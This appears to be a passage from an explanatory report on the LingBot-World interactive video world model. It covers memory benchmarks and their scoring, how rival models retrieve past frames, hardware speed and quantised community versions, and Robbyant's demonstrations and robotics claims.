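Retention is low when old structures are missing on the return. Anti-hallucination is low when the return contains structures that weren't there before.

In a made-up example, the camera returns to the courtyard and finds the old columns almost exactly where they were, along with a large new pavilion. The value of σ is 2 centimetres for both clouds. The old points are on average 2.5 centimetres from the nearest new point, so retention is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The new points are on average 10 centimetres from the nearest old one, because the pavilion has no counterpart, so anti-hallucination is 2 / 10 = 0.2. The memory score is the harmonic mean of the two:

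2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32

An ordinary average would give 0.5. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a model that keeps the columns but invents a pavilion still scores low.

The method reduces the effect of control errors but does not remove it. If the camera turns back only part of the way, some of the old scenery is missing from the return cloud and retention falls. The scores also depend only on shape, so they would not fall if the red doors came back blue or a flat poster changed its picture.

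### The scores, and what a minute does to them

The benchmark has 103 first-person memory cases. These are the results for LingBot-World and four other models:

| First-person memory | All cases | Up to 15 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds | Decline, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 72.09 | 80.10 | 72.21 | 61.84 | 22.8% |
| Lyra 2.0 | 66.49 | 73.72 | 69.52 | 53.91 | 26.9% |
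| HY-World 1.5 | 62.02 | 77.23 | 67.58 | 38.10 | 50.7% |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 55.76 | 72.96 | 59.75 | 29.91 | 59.0% |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 52.80 | about 72 | 48.65 | 35.15 | 51.0% |
| LingBot-World | 43.93 | 57.84 | 43.96 | 26.34 | 54.5% |

LingBot-World 2.0 ranked eighth of 12 models, and version 1 ranked tenth. Genie 3 led even though the testers steered it over an internet connection, where delays can shift the turning point.

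Version 2.0 beat version 1 by about nine points overall, and the two component scores show where the improvement came from. Average retention rose from 38.77 to 53.12, but anti-hallucination slipped from 62.16 to 60.01. The new version brings back more of the old scene and invents about as much as before. (The harmonic mean of these averages differs from the overall score, apparently because the testers combine the two scores for each video before averaging.)

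Version 2.0 was within about eight points of Genie 3 in the shortest cases but almost 27 points behind in the longest. A limited cache could produce this pattern. When a trip reverses itself, the last views on the way out are the first on the way back, so a model has to remember views near the turning point only briefly but views near the start for much longer. If a model's cache covers 4.5 seconds, it still holds the matching outward frames for the first 30% of the return leg on a 15-second trip, but for only the first 7.5% on a 60-second trip. For the rest, the model has to rely on the opening frames, if it keeps them, or on frames it has already generated on the way back.

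In third-person cases, the testers also checked whether the character stayed the same. A tracking program cut the character out of every 20th frame, and a vision-language model rated the whole series from 1 to 10. Converted back to that scale, version 1 averaged 6.6, version 2.0 averaged 7.6 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster, the best model, averaged 8.3. But the averages include only videos in which the character stayed on screen and could be tracked, about 36% of version 1's and 54% of version 2.0's, so they leave out cases in which LingBot-World lost the character.

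### Comparing a return with the rest of the video

*R2M-Bench* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) uses a moving camera instead of a still one. It has 100 starting pictures and three routes for each: out and back, walking combined with turns, and a closed loop. Each video has about 481 frames, or 30 seconds at 16 frames per second. The team tested the fast checkpoints of both LingBot-World versions.

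For each return, the program compares three pairs of frames from the same video:

- The revisit pair shows the first visit and the return, at least a fifth of the video apart.
- The baseline pair is about as far apart in time, but comes from moments that aren't a return.
- The short-range pair is only a few frames apart, so almost no memory is needed.

The normalised score is:

score = (revisit similarity − baseline similarity) / (short-range similarity − baseline similarity)

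It is 0 if the return looks no more familiar than any other distant moment, and 1 if it matches the first visit as closely as neighbouring frames match each other. Three invented videos show the effect:

| | Revisit | Baseline | Short-range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera barely moves | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Camera leaves, and the same courtyard returns | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
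| Camera leaves, and a different courtyard appears | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The normalised score ranks the remembered courtyard first, whereas revisit similarity alone would rank the motionless video first. However, the normalised score becomes unreliable when the camera hardly moves. In the first row, the denominator is only 0.05, so raising the revisit similarity from 0.95 to 0.96 would double the score to 0.40.

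Gu and colleagues calculate the score for 11 measures in five groups and average the groups equally. Averaging their published measures within each group gives:

| | LingBot-World | LingBot-World 2.0 | DreamX-World-Memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance (colours, textures and fine detail) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| Identity of the place | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Identity of objects | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
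| Local geometry | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Persistent state, judged by a vision-language model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| **Overall** | **0.100** | **0.141** | **0.706** |

Version 2.0's overall score of 0.141 means that returning to a place closed about 14% of the gap between two unrelated moments and two neighbouring frames. The score doesn't measure the share of places the model remembers. Some returns may have been good and others complete failures.

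HY-World 1.5 scored 0.485, Matrix-Game 3.0 scored 0.403 and Lyra 2.0 scored 0.310. For reference, the team also tested WonderWorld, which scored 1.510. WonderWorld builds a 3D scene and renders pictures from it. A score can exceed 1 because a stored scene looks the same from the same position, while neighbouring frames differ slightly when the camera moves.

Lack of movement doesn't explain LingBot-World's low scores. Its two versions produced the most motion of the seven video models, at 2.7 and 2.5 pixels per frame, compared with 2.2 for DreamX-World-Memo and 1.0 for HY-World 1.5.

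### How far to trust the normalised score

The DreamX team at Alibaba made both the benchmark and the model that won it. Seven of the benchmark's ten authors also worked on DreamX-World. In June, the team had tested its own model on ten-second videos using the same three kinds of route, and LingBot-World came last of three models on every revisit measure. The August result therefore partly repeats the team's earlier test.

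To check the score against human judgement, the team had six people rate 210 videos for consistency, motion and camera control. The overall score had a correlation of 0.547 with the consistency ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. Plain similarity did slightly better, at 0.594, but it also favoured videos with less motion. After the team adjusted for motion, control and type of route, the normalised score's correlation fell to 0.106. The raters also often disagreed, so the score is better at distinguishing models that differ widely than at ranking similar ones.

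Versions 1 and 2.0 have close scores, 0.100 and 0.141. An appendix that ranks the seven models separately on each measure gives version 2.0 a worse average rank than version 1, 6.27 against 5.27. On its own, version 2.0's higher score is weak evidence of better memory, though *WorldRoamBench* shows a larger gap in the same direction.

The program also identifies revisits from the commanded path rather than the camera's actual path, so a model that turns too far can still lose points without a memory failure.

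In both benchmarks, HY-World 1.5, Matrix-Game 3.0 and Lyra 2.0 scored higher overall for remembering places than either version of LingBot-World. NVIDIA's SANA-WM scored 59.23 in *WorldRoamBench*, ahead of both LingBot-World versions, but only 0.016 in R2M-Bench, the lowest of all. One possible reason for the difference is that the point-cloud method has no baseline to account for a camera that doesn't move far. SANA-WM's videos had about half as much motion as LingBot-World's, and two point clouds of nearly the same view would match well.

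### How rival models look up the past

*DreamX-World 1.0* (2026), the team's June report, explains how DreamX-World-Memo searches its own history for useful frames. Before generating new frames, the program compares the requested camera position with those of earlier frames and picks the frames whose view overlaps the new one. If the player turns back to the red doors after 20 seconds, the program can retrieve a frame that shows them, even though that frame is no longer in the recent history. The network then processes the retrieved, recent and new frames together.

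HY-World 1.5 also retrieves frames with overlapping views, but labels them as recent so that the network attends to them. DreamX-World labels them with their original times, so the network doesn't treat an old view of the doors as if it came just before the new frame.

The model generated the old frames it retrieves, so they may contain mistakes that grow with reuse. A door slightly crooked on the first visit could come back more crooked on each later one. The DreamX team therefore adds errors to the retrieved frames during training but keeps the target video clean. The model learns to use an old frame where it helps and to rely on its general training where the frame is visibly wrong.

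In the August test, all four models that retrieve earlier views ranked above both LingBot-World versions. Gu and colleagues classify the LingBot-World versions as using raw context, meaning recent frames with no search. Network size doesn't explain the ranking, since LingBot-World has 14 billion parameters and DreamX-World-Memo, which ranked above it, has 5 billion. But the models also differ in training data and methods, so the ranking doesn't prove that retrieval is the reason. Retrieval also doesn't guarantee memory over a minute. In the longest *WorldRoamBench* cases, Matrix-Game 3.0 scored below LingBot-World 2.0, and HY-World 1.5 scored only three points above it.

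The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to version 2.0. Robbyant's live system ranks past frames by their relevance to the current controls, while the public commands use a fixed window. If the testers ran the public code unchanged, their results apply to the public release, and Robbyant's own service could do better.

A third design keeps a running summary of the past. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds*, describe it for JoyAI-Echo-1.5, a model from the Chinese retailer JD. Its cache holds only the opening and the most recent chunks. To keep some trace of what came between, the model updates a fixed-size set of numbers as the video continues:

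s_t = λ s_{t−1} + (1 − λ) u_t

Here s_t is the summary at step t, u_t is the new information, and λ is a value between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the summary changes. A view keeps 35% of its original weight after ten updates if λ is 0.9, and 37% after a hundred if λ is 0.99. The model learns a separate λ for each channel, so some parts of the summary can change quickly while others preserve older information.

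The summary takes the same amount of memory after an hour as after a minute, whereas a library of old frames keeps growing. But everything has to fit in that fixed space, so the summary may preserve the layout of a courtyard better than the order of three posters on its wall. Duan and colleagues report leading results for long-term persistence on another benchmark, SANA-WM-Bench. SANA-WM also relies on a running summary, and its score of 0.016 in R2M-Bench suggests that such a summary doesn't ensure that a model can reproduce a place it showed earlier.

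### The January clips in light of the tests

Robbyant's five January sequences, including the Stonehenge clip, show that the first model can bring back a landmark after up to a minute out of view. Low average test scores are consistent with these clips, because a model that usually fails can still produce five successes. The tests also include the failures that a selection of clips leaves out, and they cover many ordinary streets and rooms.

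The outside tests and Robbyant's memory clips may also have used different checkpoints. *WorldRoamBench* and R2M-Bench tested the fast models, but Robbyant didn't say which model made its clips. The Base model can generate both views of a landmark together, so it could be better at returning to a landmark than these scores suggest. However, users can't steer it live.

The scores for different lengths are the most useful guide for live play. Version 2.0 has a good chance of showing a player the same courtyard after a brief look away. Parts of it are more likely to have changed if the player walks around for most of a minute before returning, and neither benchmark tested a longer absence.

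## Running the models and putting them to use

Anyone can download LingBot-World, but few people own hardware that can run it fast enough to play. *WorldRoamBench* timed both fast 14-billion-parameter checkpoints on a single Nvidia H20, a data-centre GPU, at 832 by 480 pixels. Version 1 generated 1.79 frames per second and version 2.0 generated 1.75. At that speed, version 1 takes 6.7 seconds to generate a 12-frame chunk, which plays for 0.75 seconds. A one-minute walk through the courtyard would take about nine minutes to generate.

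On one H20, none of the ten open models in the test generated video as fast as it plays back, but some came much closer. Yume 1.5 generated 6.49 frames per second at 1,280 by 704 pixels, about eight times as many pixels per second as LingBot-World.

### Why Robbyant's figure is nine times higher

Robbyant got its 16 frames per second on "one GPU node", and its example commands divide the work among eight GPUs. Eight H20s would reach 14.3 frames per second if speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, but it rises by less because they have to exchange data during attention. The H20 is also slow for this work because Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market with much less computing power than an H100, to comply with US export rules.

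Software also affects speed. NVIDIA's *Models*, the documentation for its FlashDreams software, compares three programs running LingBot-World-Fast on four GPUs. The times below are for the four denoising steps of one chunk. The frame rates in brackets assume 12 frames per chunk, as in *WorldRoamBench*.

| Program | Four H100s | Four GB200s | Four GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbyant's released code | 1,950 ms (6.2) | 1,113 ms (10.8) | 1,032 ms (11.6) |
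| LightX2V | 740 ms (16.2) | 717 ms (16.7) | 602 ms (19.9) |
| FlashDreams | 629 ms (19.1) | 449 ms (26.7) | 394 ms (30.5) |

These frame rates are upper limits, because the times leave out decoding and the extra pass that stores a finished chunk in the cache. If that pass takes as long as one denoising step, FlashDreams's rate on four H100s falls from 19.1 to 15.3 frames per second.

So 16 frames per second is believable for a good server with optimised software. But going from four H100s to eight would at best double the speed of Robbyant's released code to 12.3 frames per second, so Robbyant probably used faster GPUs or better-optimised code for its own measurement. However, NVIDIA made all three programs use the same attention software, which may have slowed Robbyant's code compared with its normal settings.

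The timings also help check Robbyant's claim of a delay under one second. At 16 frames per second, the server starts a 12-frame chunk every 0.75 seconds. Denoising takes 0.39 seconds on four GB300s, so a player would wait 0.39 to 1.14 seconds after a key press, or about 0.77 seconds on average, plus decoding time. An average delay under one second is therefore plausible on very fast hardware, but some key presses would take longer.

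### Setting up a live session

According to NVIDIA, version 1's Fast model needs at least about 120 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than a single 80-gigabyte H100 has. The download is about 70 gigabytes, and NVIDIA advises keeping 200 gigabytes of disk space free.

Robbyant's guide for version 1 has no command for starting a live session, but other developers have since released servers that can run one. NVIDIA provides a four-GPU server that a player opens in a web browser. SGLang's server accepts the WASD and IJKL keys while the model runs, and the player can also send a new text prompt between chunks. SGLang's examples use four GPUs for version 1 and eight for version 2.0. Gao and colleagues point to SGLang and FlashDreams for developers who want to run version 2.0 themselves.

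The 1.3-billion-parameter model should be much easier to run, since its weights take up only 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. But Robbyant's script assigns it four GPUs by default, so it may still not run live on a home computer.

### Smaller versions for home computers

Community developers have made LingBot-World fit on cheaper hardware through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The weights of version 1's Base model take 56 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 14 gigabytes at 4 bits. cahlen's *LingBot-World NF4 Quantized* is a 4-bit version of Base (Cam) that fits in the 32 gigabytes of GPU memory on an RTX 5090 desktop card. Robbyant recommends it to users with limited memory but warns of a slight loss of image quality and consistency. Like the original Base, it doesn't run live.

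RealRebelAI's *LingBot-World-v2 14B causal-fast* runs version 2.0 on an RTX 3070, a gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The compressed weights are 11.7 gigabytes, too large for the card, so the program keeps them in the computer's ordinary memory and streams them to the card as needed.

The key-value cache is a separate problem. At Robbyant's settings it takes up about 21 gigabytes, according to RealRebelAI. The community version lowers the default resolution to 256 by 448 pixels, which reduces each latent frame from 1,560 positions to 448. It also shortens the window of past frames from 18 to 6:

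21 gigabytes × (448 / 1,560) × (6 / 18) ≈ 2 gigabytes

The picture has less than a third as many pixels, and the window covers only about 1.5 seconds at 16 frames per second if it counts latent frames. The courtyard's doors would drop out of the recent history soon after the player looked away. Version 2.0 has trouble with return visits at its normal settings, so this version would probably handle them worse.

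This version doesn't run live either. The user writes a sequence of movements, and the program then renders the video. RealRebelAI suggests starting with 21 frames, or 1.3 seconds of video, which is enough to try out the controls.

Other teams have designed models for a single GPU from the start. Amap's ABot-World-0 generates 720p video at up to 16 frames per second on one RTX 5090, according to *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU*. Low-precision weights, a small decoder and a limited cache help keep its GPU memory use to about 19 gigabytes. Its developers report a 1.2-second delay between a key press and the first decoded frame that responds to it. They released the weights on 9 July 2026, the same day as LingBot-World 2.0, according to the model's download page, *ABot World 0 5B LF* (2026).

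ABot-World-0 generates 720p video at 16 frames per second on one desktop graphics card. That is 2.3 times as many pixels per second as LingBot-World-Fast produces at 480p on a server. The speed is its developers' own figure, from the fastest of several configurations. *Zing-0.5*, from the Seedleap.ai team, also runs on one GPU and accepts keyboard input and new prompts during a session. For playing at home, models like these are more practical than either 14-billion-parameter version of LingBot-World.

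### Adding snow, fireworks and fish

In January, Robbyant demonstrated three uses for the first version. The simplest was changing a scene with text. *Advancing Open-source World Models* starts from two pictures, a flight towards a jungle temple and a view of the Trevi Fountain in Rome, and continues each in several ways. Some prompts change the whole scene, for example to winter, night or pixel art. Others add something, such as fireworks in the sky or fish in the fountain.

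The report has pictures of these results but no measurements. Robbyant could have tried 100 prompts and counted how many produced the requested event, how long each took to appear, and how often the camera stopped following its path. It could also have turned the camera away from the fountain and back to see whether the fish were still there.

For the scene-wide changes, Robbyant also used a variant of Ditto, a system for editing videos from written instructions. Robbyant doesn't explain how LingBot-World and the Ditto variant worked together, so a user who downloads only LingBot-World may not be able to reproduce those examples. New prompts that users send through SGLang's server may have no effect on Version 1, since Robbyant's January report doesn't describe training the model on prompts that change during a video.

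### An agent that chooses ten seconds of movement

For the second demonstration, Robbyant trained a software agent to explore by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from Alibaba, on images paired with the actions that followed them. Given one image, the agent chooses movement and camera keys for the next ten seconds. A program converts the keys into a camera path, and LingBot-World generates the video.

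In the courtyard, the agent might choose to walk towards the red doors for six seconds and then look left for four. It makes this whole plan before LingBot-World generates any frames. If a cyclist crosses the path after two seconds, the agent can't stop, because it won't see another picture until the ten seconds are over. A robot in a busy street would need to update its plan far more often.

According to Robbyant's account of the training, the agent learned by imitating actions in the same data Robbyant had collected for the world model, not by trial and error inside the simulator. LingBot-World then rendered the walks that the trained agent chose. This shows that a program can steer the model, but it doesn't match Robbyant's description of the agent as using the simulator to learn how to explore.

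Robbyant published sample videos but no score for the agent. A simple test would have compared the agent with a program that always holds down the W key, measuring how much of each scene each one explored and how often it walked into something. Without such a comparison, readers can't tell whether the agent chooses sensible routes or merely plausible key presses.

### Rebuilding generated places in 3D

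The third demonstration turned generated videos into point clouds, using existing networks that estimate 3D shape from pictures. Robbyant shows indoor, outdoor and science-fiction scenes, and describes the results as accurate and consistent. If objects had shifted between frames, the networks would have had trouble placing each one at a single location, so a clean point cloud is some evidence of a stable scene.

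Robbyant reports no error figures for these reconstructions, and the networks may smooth over small inconsistencies. *WorldRoamBench* later tested the fast models. In 20 cases, the testers took the starting picture from a 3D engine, so they could also capture the scene from later camera positions. They compared landmarks in the generated frames with these reference views. Version 1 scored 38.25 out of 100, version 2.0 scored 70.17, and Genie 3 scored 77.90.

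Version 2.0 is clearly better here and almost level with Genie 3. Version 1's low score suggests that Robbyant's three clean examples weren't typical of Fast, although Robbyant may have made them with Base.

Robbyant proposes using such point clouds as training data for robots. The clouds could supply many different room layouts, but they contain no information about which surfaces are solid, how heavy a chair is or which way a door opens. Developers would have to add those properties before a robot could practise moving furniture.

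### Could a robot learn in these worlds?

Robbyant claims that robots could learn in LingBot-World. A convincing test would be to train one controller with the generated worlds and another without them, then compare the two on a real robot or in an independent simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber ran a simple test of this kind in Doom in 2018, but Robbyant's January report contains nothing comparable.

The model's controls limit the kinds of robot it could train. LingBot-World-Fast takes a camera path as input, which suits a drone or a wheeled robot with a camera fairly well. It has no input for the joint and gripper commands a robot arm needs. A developer would also need a separate program to check whether a robot had completed its task, because LingBot-World has no coordinates to show, for example, whether the robot had reached a door.

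Version 1 rarely stops the camera at obstacles, so a delivery robot trained in it and rewarded for crossing the courtyard quickly might learn to drive through a column.

Training would also be slow, because learning by trial and error often takes millions of steps. A whole GPU server running at 16 frames per second takes about 17 hours to generate one million frames, and a single H20 would take six and a half days. Generated worlds could still be useful for showing a robot's vision system more kinds of streets and weather, since that doesn't require accurate collisions, but this too would need testing.

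### LingBot-VA is a different model

Robbyant's strong results for robot control come from LingBot-VA, not LingBot-World. On LingBot-VA's download page, *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, Robbyant credits Alibaba's Wan as the backbone and doesn't mention LingBot-World as a component.

LingBot-VA predicts the next video frames and the robot's next actions in one interleaved sequence. For example, it might predict frames of a gripper closing around a cup, along with the commands that close it. Its video prediction is part of the robot's controller, whereas LingBot-World would provide an environment for training a separate controller.

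Robbyant reports these average success rates over 50 simulated tasks:

| Model | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 92.9% | 91.6% |
| Motus | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 76.8% |
| X-VLA | 72.9% | 72.8% |
| π0 | 65.9% | 58.4% |

LingBot-VA lost 1.3 points in the hard setting, while π0.5 lost 5.9. This is good evidence that learning to predict video can help a robot act. The test didn't use LingBot-World, so it doesn't show that a robot can learn by practising there.

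### Signs of adoption

Much of the documented outside work on LingBot-World makes it faster or smaller. NVIDIA's *FlashDreams* page lists it among eight supported model families, alongside NVIDIA's own driving model. Support from NVIDIA, SGLang and LightX2V suggests that developers expect people to run LingBot-World, and it makes the model easier to use in research. Outside researchers have also benchmarked the model, which they could do without asking Robbyant for access because the weights are public.

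The public versions on Reactor and LingGuang let people try the model itself. A game built with it would be stronger evidence of commercial demand.

Downloads of version 1's Fast model grew during 2026. In the spring, Robbyant's page on Hugging Face showed 7,540, and by late August inclusionAI's collection page showed about 24,000. A copy in the format of the Diffusers software library had another 1,960 downloads. Base (Cam) had more likes than Fast (341 against 22), probably because Base (Cam) came out during the publicity in January.

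Hugging Face normally counts downloads over the previous month, so the two figures for Fast suggest monthly use roughly tripled. They don't measure the number of users, because one automated server can download the same model many times. RealRebelAI's version for 8-gigabyte cards, which many more people could run at home, had 23 downloads in a month.
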